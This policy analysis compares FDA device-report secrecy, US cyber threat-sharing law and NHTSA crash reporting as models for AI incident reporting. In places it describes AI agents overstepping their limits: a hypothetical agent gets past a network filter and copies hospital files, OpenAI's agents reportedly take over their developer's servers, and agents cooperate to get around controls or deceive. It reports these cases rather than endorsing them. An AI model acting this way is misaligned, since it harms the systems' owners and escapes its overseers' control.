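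If a surgeon's stapler misfired that year and she searched MAUDE, she would have found so few reports that she might have blamed her own technique or a single faulty device. She probably would not have known to check the internal database. According to California Healthline, few of the patient safety experts whom reporters contacted had heard of it. An incomplete public database can mislead people more than no database would, because they may take a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

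Kaiser Health News' *Hidden Harm* exposed the programme in March 2019 and counted at least 1.1 million hidden reports since 2016. The FDA wrote to health care providers about staplers almost immediately. RAPS's *FDA flags 41000 adverse event reports* recorded that the agency had received more than 41,000 reports about staplers and staples between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. That is more than 5,000 a year, while the public figure for 2016 was fewer than 100. The difference may be because the FDA counted staples as well as staplers.

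According to Becker's Hospital Review's *56k surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public*, the FDA's count of stapler malfunctions and injuries from 2011 to 2018 rose to more than 110,000 once it included the summaries, and the agency had kept more than half of them out of public view. Surgeons therefore could not find those reports in the database they used.

In May 2019, the FDA announced that it would end the programme and require manufacturers to file individual reports that anyone could read in MAUDE (Brennan, 2019, *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices*). It released the old reports in June, seven months after the Implant Files, an investigation of medical devices by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), drew attention to the industry's failures (ICIJ, *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*).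 The FDA kept this archive separate from MAUDE, so a researcher studying an older device has to search both.

The FDA also proposed in 2019 to put staplers in a higher-risk category, which would require FDA review before sale. By then it had been receiving the summaries for 18 years. It may have begun analysing the reports before the press coverage, so publicity may only have sped up a decision already under way. Still, the FDA had enough evidence to warn surgeons during those years and did not.

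### When a published total would have helped

Manufacturers had to file the six million device reports, so the reports do not show that secrecy makes companies more forthcoming. They are a better guide to what happens when a regulator receives reports and publishes nothing. The EU's rules for AI come closest to that situation, since they do not require officials to publish even a yearly total.

The FDA could have alerted surgeons without naming any manufacturer by publishing that it had received about 10,000 reports of stapler problems in 2016. Surgeons would have known to take more care, and researchers would have known what to ask for. The count would have had to be specific to staplers, because a single total for all devices would have hidden those reports among hundreds of thousands of others. California's yearly report on AI incidents could fail in the same way if Cal OES publishes only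 an overall number.

Under the two American schemes, hospitals sent reports to PSOs, which mostly did not pass them on, and device makers sent reports to a regulator, which kept many of them from the public. An AI law that protects companies' reports would therefore also need to require whoever receives them to warn other developers about a recurring fault within a fixed time, and to state publicly how many reports its figures leave out.

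## Cybersecurity: legal protection for companies that share

Cybersecurity offers the closest American precedent for AI companies reporting their own problems to the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that warn the government or one another about cyber threats. It limits lawsuits, records requests, antitrust claims and regulatory action. The government's automated sharing system also hides the sender's name from other participants. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will make some reports compulsory, but its reporting duties had not taken effect by November 2026.

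### What a company may share

The 2015 Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe or identify a threat or a weakness, such as a method of defeating a security control, and "defensive measures", which detect, prevent or reduce one. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice, gives the example of an engineering company that suffers a break-in and tells others which types of file the intruder took. The company could not count on the same protection if it shared a compromised computer's entire hard drive or its network logs in bulk, because much of that material would not be needed to describe the threat. It must also share for a cybersecurity purpose, and first remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

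These definitions would cover only part of a report on an AI incident. If Company A's agent got past a network filter and copied a hospital's files, the definitions would cover a description of the technique. They would probably also cover a faulty procedure that let the technique work, since the Act counts weaknesses in procedures as vulnerabilities. An explanation of how training had made the agent willing to attack a hospital would be harder to fit under them. A complete trace of the agent's actions, which SAFE's draft asks members to preserve, would closely resemble a bulk log. The Act is therefore better suited to helping others block the same attack than to helping other developers avoid building such an agent.

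### The protections and their gaps

The U.S. Code and the guidance set out what happens to information that a company shares under the Act.

| What a company may fear | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue it for sharing | The incident itself can still lead to a lawsuit |
| Public-records requests | Federal, state and local disclosure laws do not apply | Covers only indicators and defensive measures |
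| Antitrust claims | Competitors may exchange threat information | Only for cybersecurity purposes |
| Regulators | They may not use the information to regulate lawful activity, including by enforcement | They may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Loss of trade secrets or legal privilege | Sharing with the federal government does not waive either | The information must qualify under the Act |
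| Other companies learning its name | The automated system withholds it unless the sender agrees | The government knows it |

The limit on the first protection matters most for AI companies. According to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), "No cause of action shall lie" against a private company for sharing or receiving threat information in the way the Act requires. This protects only the act of sharing. A customer could not sue Company A for passing on details of the attack, but the hospital could still sue it over the copied files. The legal cost of the incident, L in the first section's calculation, would therefore hardly change.

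The protection also depends on where the company sends the information. To share with the federal government, it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process, which takes submissions by automated system, web form or email. It may also write to its federal regulator about a threat, or discuss an indicator it has already shared. If it sends the information to the FBI instead, it keeps the other protections but loses this one, even if the FBI immediately forwards the information to the department. A company that has just discovered an escaped AI agent might easily contact the FBI first.

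The limit on regulators applies to "lawful" activity, so it may not help a company accused of breaking the law. Federal agencies may also use what they receive to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including offences under the main federal anti-hacking statute. This is rarely a problem for a bank that reports an attack by criminals, because the bank wants them prosecuted. But Company A would be reporting a break-in by its own agent, so the report could be used to investigate Company A itself.

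Companies also get protection from lawsuits when they share with each other, including through a private exchange. SAFE has no safe harbour of its own, but its members could probably rely on the 2015 Act when they exchanged threat indicators. They could not rely on it for everything else SAFE wants them to report.

All of this sharing is voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, the Act doesn't let a federal body require a company to provide information, or withhold indicators from a company because it has contributed none. This makes joining less threatening, but it also means a company can receive everyone else's warnings for years without sending any.

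### The automated system lost more than half its participants

The main channel under the Act is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), run by the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A company's software sends an indicator, such as the internet address of a server sending malicious traffic, in a standard format. The government checks it, removes anything that should not be shared and passes it to every participant.

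The department's inspector general has reviewed the system every two years.

| Period | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | The department had met the Act's basic requirements, but participants needed to share more and CISA needed more staff for training and outreach |
| 2019–2020 | Participation and the volume of information had grown, but quality was not always adequate |
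| 2020–2022 | Participants fell from 304 to 135, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93% |
| 2023–2024 | CISA had met the Act's requirements but had no final plan for the system after the Act expired |

The findings for the first period come from DHS OIG (2020), and those for the second come from Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* gives the figures for the fall, and DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) covers the last period.

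The number of participants fell by 56% in two years, but the Act was in force throughout, so a change in the legal protections can't explain the fall. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep organisations that would supply data. By 2022 use of the system was at its lowest since 2017, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

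The 93% fall in indicators is weaker evidence about companies than it appears, since it happened mainly because a single federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns. That agency had evidently supplied so much of the total that the number of indicators could have fallen almost as far even if every company had kept sharing as before. A few patient safety organisations dominated the national hospital database in a similar way.

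Companies may also have found the system not useful enough to justify the effort. The inspector general concluded that the information in 2019 and 2020 was not always good enough to help participants identify and stop threats. A joint review by several inspectors general found that the most significant barriers to sharing concerned AIS, which sends out "one all-inclusive feed" (summarised in Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*). Some federal agencies were also reluctant to share information that was classified or might jeopardise an operation. A security team that gets thousands of addresses with little explanation has to work out which ones matter to it, and may decide that a commercial service does this better.

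An exchange for AI incidents would have trouble even using the format. An internet address fits into a standard field, and a firewall can block it within seconds, but a warning that agents have started cooperating to get around their controls needs several paragraphs, which an engineer has to read.

### The law lapsed, and then lapsed again

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year term and let it expire on 30 September 2025. On 12 November it extended the Act, but only until 30 January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to prepare for another lapse in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). The Act lapsed again at the end of January. On 3 February President Trump signed a renewal that ran until 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that shared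 an indicator in October 2025 was therefore protected, but it couldn't have known that when it decided to share.

The Act is now on its third temporary extension. Trump signed a stopgap funding bill on 3 September 2026, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), and it extends the Act until 11 December. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035, but in early November the Senate had not started debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who wants the renewal to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

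The 2025 lapse might have been a useful test of which protection companies cared about. It removed the shield against lawsuits and the protections concerning records requests, antitrust and regulators. The government could in principle have kept its promise to hide a sender's name from other participants, because that promise is part of how it runs AIS. If companies had continued to share with their names hidden but without the legal shield, that would suggest the shield mattered less than they claimed.

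The evidence falls well short of that. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm that advises companies on legal risk, warned three days after the Act expired that sharing "may be chilled", but this was a prediction rather than a measurement. Even a full set of monthly figures would be hard to interpret, because the first lapse coincided with a federal government shutdown. Companies might have shared less because they had lost their legal protection, or because they doubted that anyone was there to read what they sent. Losing the exemption from records requests would also have made companies' anonymity less secure.

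Four days before the Act expired, the inspector general warned that CISA had not finished planning what to do with AIS afterwards. An AI reporting law with an expiry date would face the same problem, and a company's lawyers might advise it not to describe an incident candidly if its legal protection could expire before any resulting lawsuit ended.

### Compulsory reports with anonymised summaries

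The 2015 Act does not require anybody to report an incident. The 2022 Act partly aims to fill this gap, as JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains. Companies in 16 critical sectors, including health care, finance, energy and information technology, will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

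The Act comes closer than any other American law discussed here to combining mandatory reporting with anonymity and legal protection. CISA must publish aggregated, anonymised observations from companies' reports every quarter. When it shares a report's contents with other companies or the public, it must conceal the victim's identity. Companies' reports are exempt from public-records laws. Government bodies generally may not take enforcement action against a company using information they obtained only through its report.

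The 2022 Act also covers court evidence, which the 2015 Act largely doesn't address. A plaintiff can't obtain a company's report, or drafts and other documents that the company created solely to prepare it, or use any of them at trial. Plaintiffs can still obtain the company's ordinary records. The Patient Safety Act similarly protects a hospital's analysis but not its medical records. However, the 2022 Act protects reports that the law requires, and Kentucky's Supreme Court refused hospitals that protection for compulsory reports.

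A company that stays silent loses much of this protection. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report an incident, it can request the information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators. A company that wants to hide an incident therefore has to weigh reporting it now with protection against having to disclose it later without protection. California's law doesn't give AI developers this choice, because a report sent on time has no more protection from the Attorney General than a late one.

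Nobody can yet say whether this works, because companies don't yet have to report. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, and the expected completion date slipped from October 2025 to May 2026 and then to September 2026. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the Act, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Companies had complained about the rule's cost, breadth and overlap with other federal reporting duties. CISA improved its voluntary reporting form in the meantime, but the quarterly summaries can't draw on compulsory reports until the rule takes effect.

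Anonymity should be much easier to maintain in cybersecurity than in frontier AI. CISA estimated that the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If a summary described how attackers had got into several hospitals through the same flaw, readers would have little chance of identifying the hospitals.

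However, the duty falls mainly on the victim. If Company A's agent copied files from a hospital's server, the hospital would probably have to report the incident if it were large enough for the rule to cover it. Company A might have nothing to report, because nobody had breached its own systems. The government would learn that somebody had taken the files, but it might not learn that an AI agent had done it, or which model the agent ran on. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent without knowing whose agent it was.

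However, if an agent took over its developer's own servers without permission, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face, that might count as an incident at the developer. It would depend on the final rule's definitions and on whether the developer belonged to one of the 16 sectors.

### Breach laws that name the company

State data breach laws take almost the opposite approach. They require a company that has lost personal data to tell the people affected, and many also require it to tell the state attorney general. The company reports under its own name to an official who can take it to court, and several attorneys general post the notices online.

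Kesari's 2023 study, the source of the 10.1% fall in identity-theft complaints that Wei and Heim cite, suggests that these laws help. We would expect them to do little good if naming a company only made it more secretive.

States began requiring reports to the attorney general in different years, so researchers can estimate the effect. As an invented example, suppose that complaints fall from 100 to 81 per 100,000 people in a state that adopts the rule, and from 100 to 90 over the same years in similar states without it. The fall to 90 would probably have happened anyway, so a researcher would attribute only the further fall from 90 to 81, a 10% reduction, to the rule.

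A result like this is reasonable evidence that the rule makes companies more careful. But complaints measure theft imperfectly, because many victims never complain and others don't know where their data leaked from. A state that toughens its breach law may also protect consumers in other ways, such as by prosecuting more fraud. And a company that improves its security because of one state's law will usually protect customers in other states too, which would make the rule look less effective than it is.

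The finding also concerns harm rather than disclosure. Complaints could fall because companies had fewer breaches, even if they concealed a larger share of those they had. The finding does not separate the effect of publicity from the effect of answering to an enforcer, either. An attorney general who kept every company's name secret might have achieved much the same reduction, as long as companies believed he would act on their reports. For AI, the finding is therefore stronger evidence against promising companies immunity from regulators than against hiding their names from the public.

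Companies can still avoid reporting under a compulsory law if its definitions leave a loophole. Many breach laws exempt encrypted data, because a thief can't read it without the key. But if the exemption doesn't mention the key, a company can treat a breach as exempt even when the thief also took the key and can read every record. Legislators can close this loophole by requiring a report whenever the thief may have the key.

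Hiding the company's name would do little to close such a loophole, because the company has no duty to report. California's AI law has a similar weakness, since it leaves developers to judge whether an agent's deception has materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Which protection companies ask for

Companies cite protection from lawsuits when they lobby for the 2015 Act. In November 2026, 35 business associations representing banks, utilities and other industries wrote to Congress urging it to extend the Act's liability protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They argued that the speed of sharing depends on the "legal certainty" that the Act provides.

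Several associations made a similar argument about AI in an earlier letter, sent to House leaders in July. They said that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse where companies and agencies work together to find and fix software flaws quickly, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, according to Federal News Network. Companies apparently want legal protection even when they share information about software flaws, which embarrass them less than an attack by their own AI agent would.

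This suggests that legal protection matters more to the associations than anonymity, but the letters make the difference look larger than it is. The associations were writing about a bill to renew the legal protections, so they had no reason to mention anonymity, which nobody was proposing to remove. Their members are also mostly potential victims of cyberattacks. A bank that reports an attempted break-in may worry that sharing the details will breach a privacy law, but it has done nothing shameful. An AI developer reporting that its agent broke into a bank would have much more reason to want anonymity.

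The record of AIS is a further reason for caution. The system hid companies' names and protected them from lawsuits over sharing, but more than half of the participants still left in two years. Those protections may have made companies willing to try AIS, but CISA also had to send them useful warnings to keep them participating.

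## Driving automation: crash reports that name the company

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation, and it publishes the reports with the companies' names. A few companies dominate this market, as in AI, so NHTSA's experience gives some idea of what might happen if California named AI developers.

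NHTSA's Standing General Order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. The order named 106 companies as of May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

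### What a company has to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. A crash counts if the driving automation system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

| Deadline | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | The same, except tow-aways |
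| 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Nothing |

The reporting period begins when the company receives "notice", which includes a newspaper article, a customer's complaint or an unproven claim in a lawsuit. If Waymo read on 4 June that one of its cars had knocked down a cyclist, it would have to report the crash by 9 June even if it doubted the story. If it later learned something materially different, it would have to update the report.

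NHTSA deliberately left less to the company's judgement than California's AI law does. An air bag either deployed or it didn't.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. California's maximum penalty for failing to report an AI incident is $1 million per violation.

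### What companies can keep from the public

NHTSA updates its public files monthly. The files include the company's name, the car's make and model, the month of the crash, the road conditions and what the car hit, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The agency removes personal information, the day of the month and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

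A company may ask NHTSA to treat three other items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the request.

The third item matters most to anyone trying to learn from a crash. Torque News found that Tesla had withheld the accounts of all 18 of its robotaxi crashes by early June 2026. Waymo's accounts often exceeded 200 words and described individual manoeuvres, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gave similar detail. An engineer at a rival company can learn how a crash happened from Waymo's reports but not from Tesla's.

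Unlike these crash reports, NASA's aviation reports describe the mistake but omit the airline's name. That makes them more useful for preventing future crashes, but a passenger choosing a robotaxi would prefer to know the company's name.

### One or two companies dominate

The first counts by company appeared in 2022, and WHDH, a Boston television station, reported them. The last row of the table comes from Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relayed figures from Reuters in December 2024.

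| Crashes | Total | Largest reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, first published counts | 367 | Tesla 273 (74%) |
| Automated driving, first published counts | 130 | Waymo 62 (48%), Transdev 34 (26%), Cruise 23 (18%) |
| Fatal crashes reported by late 2024 | 45 | Tesla 40 (89%) |

Tesla accounted for about three quarters of the driver assistance crashes in 2022, so readers could usually have guessed the company even if NHTSA had removed the names. Tesla and Waymo would both have exceeded the former antitrust test's 25% limit on any one company's share of pooled data.

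More recent robotaxi counts show the same pattern. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by early October, Waymo had reported 186 crashes in 2026 in Los Angeles County alone, about ten times Tesla's nationwide robotaxi total in June. Cruise has closed. For driver assistance, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter, counted 950 Tesla crashes with air bag deployments from January to September 2026. That count is large, but it doesn't show Tesla's share of the total.

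Even a company with few crashes would be easy to recognise. A driverless Jaguar I-PACE in California almost certainly belongs to Waymo, and only Zoox operates its unusual vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent tracker, has matched 2,686 reports to known fleets using the 11 characters of the vehicle identification number that NHTSA leaves visible. The report numbers also give clues, since Waymo's begin with 30270 and Zoox's with 30610. To hide the companies, NHTSA would have to remove the models, vehicle identification numbers, report numbers and probably the cities, which would leave researchers with very little information.

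### What the names made possible

By late 2024, NHTSA had used the reports in investigations of crashes involving six companies, including Tesla and Cruise, Engadget reported. The agency says driver assistance reports have informed numerous investigations. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 over software that caused them to hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Minor crashes of this sort appear in the monthly reports, so the order gives NHTSA a good chance of noticing a pattern.

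NHTSA could still investigate and seek recalls if it knew the companies' names but kept them secret. Publishing the names mainly helps people outside the agency. The Los Angeles Times based its count on a public dashboard that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built from the reports. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, calls the order the only national source of data on crashes involving self-driving vehicles.

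The institute's findings favoured Waymo. The institute could compare Waymo with human drivers because Waymo voluntarily publishes how far its cars travel without a driver. Waymo's own researchers used the crash reports for a similar comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), which covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo also publishes the exact dates and places of its crashes, which NHTSA withholds, as the company's release notes (2025) show.

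Naming a company can lead it to disclose more than the law requires. Once its crash count was public, Waymo had good reason to publish its mileage, which made the count look better. It would have had less reason if its crashes had been reported only as part of an industry total. Tesla's redactions suggest that a company can also respond by disclosing less, although Tesla may have had commercial reasons for them.

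Some useful research can be done without naming companies. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, by NHTSA analyst Wiacek (2026), pooled 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 without identifying any company. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes, another vehicle ran into the automated one. That gives engineers a reason to look at how their cars brake and wait in traffic. Cal OES could publish similar findings about AI agents.

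### Why raw counts mislead

Carmakers have objected to the order since it began. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's main trade association, complained to NHTSA that the figures don't account for how many vehicles a company has or how far they travel. For example, a company with 10 crashes in a million miles has five times the crash rate of one with 100 crashes in 50 million miles, but the public files show only the number of crashes.

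According to Engadget, Tesla "despises" the crash-reporting requirement and believes the data could mislead consumers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more crash data from them in real time.

The second problem is harder to fix. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in 50 million miles.

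| | Carmaker with automatic data | Carmaker relying on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the company knows about | 95 | 30 |
| Published crashes per million miles | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| True crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Adding mileage data would not correct this comparison, and might mislead readers more by making it look scientific. The carmaker with better monitoring would still look three times as dangerous as its equally safe competitor. AI developers would have the same problem, since a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that barely looks. A public ranking by number of incidents could discourage companies from searching.

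Crash counts are also a poor measure of fault or severity. Wiacek found that automated vehicles were stationary in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged. More than 80% of Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 caused no apparent injuries.

NHTSA agrees that people should be careful when comparing companies, and its website explains both problems at length. But in May 2026 it declined to require companies to report mileage. It described the order as an early warning system for defects, not a scorecard, and said it could request mileage when investigating a company. This is reasonable for the agency, but passengers and journalists have no power to request those figures.

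NHTSA had already relaxed the order in 2025. It removed the duty to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a robotaxi, and it stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. It also gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one. NHTSA estimates that the order now requires 19,208 hours of work a year from the industry, down from 31,319.

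The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the reporting order altogether, because about half of new vehicles now offer a version of the technology and carmakers must check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. In 2024, President Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order, calling the data collection excessive. NHTSA kept the order and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Unless it does so or extends the order again, the duty to report will end in April 2028.

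### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to report under its own name and still gave NHTSA an incomplete account of its worst crash. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

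Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. The order at that time required a report within a day and an update within ten days, and Cruise left the dragging out of both. The reports accurately conveyed that the robotaxi had struck a woman whom another car had thrown in front of it, but not the most important safety failure, which was that the robotaxi then moved again and caused further injuries.

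Regulators discovered the omission because they obtained the full video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had at first shown it footage ending when the car stopped, and that it learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the crash.

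The fines came later and were modest:

- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, settled with Cruise for $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and required Cruise to follow a plan to improve its reporting.
- Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

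Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than these fines, which came to about $2.1 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though its high cost was also a reason.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It found that executives had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision. Fear of publicity seems to have affected what Cruise disclosed, as supporters of anonymised reporting would expect. But anonymity could hardly have helped, because the crash happened on a city street and the press already knew whose car was involved. Cruise also had reason to fear regulators, who could take its cars off the road.

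The video exposed the omission. Publishing Cruise's name did not, because the public file would have repeated whatever Cruise wrote. Few AI incidents leave comparable evidence that officials can obtain so quickly.

### Whether companies are holding back reports

The Cruise case shows that a company can leave out the worst part of a crash, but not how often this happens. NHTSA checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had submitted some reports months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. A company may report late to avoid attention or by mistake, and only its internal records are likely to show which.

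Some dangerous events are missing because the order doesn't cover them. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether a software recall had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Nobody reported a collision, so these near misses fell outside the order. NHTSA has refused to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. Outsiders often see near misses on public roads, unlike those inside an AI developer. For example, NHTSA contacted Tesla because of videos showing its robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road.

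Researchers could estimate how many crashes are missing from NHTSA's data by comparing it with an independent list, such as police records. Suppose police in one city recorded 80 reportable crashes involving a company's robotaxis, the company reported 100 to NHTSA, and 60 appeared on both lists. The company therefore reported 75% of the crashes the police recorded. If it reported the same share of all its crashes, there were about 133 in total, and about 33 are missing from NHTSA's data. The real gap would probably be larger, since police tend to hear about serious crashes, which are the hardest for a company to leave out.

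Outsiders can do this for a particular company only if they know which reports are its, and they need exact dates to match the lists reliably. Waymo is the easiest company to check because of its voluntary disclosures. If NHTSA removed names and dates to encourage candour, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether companies had become more candid.

A gap between the lists would still not prove that a company hid crashes. A carmaker may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car with driver assistance, whereas a robotaxi company with cameras and sensors in every vehicle has much less excuse for not knowing. Investigators would need to compare when staff first learned of each missing crash with when, if ever, the company reported it.

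Even that would not show whether naming companies makes them report less, because there is no anonymous version of the order to compare it with. The months before the first publication in 2022 can't serve as a comparison, because NHTSA had told companies from the start that it intended to make most of the information public. A better test would keep the names of a randomly chosen group of companies confidential and check every company's reports against police and insurance records. But there are so few robotaxi operators that a single company's habits could decide the result.
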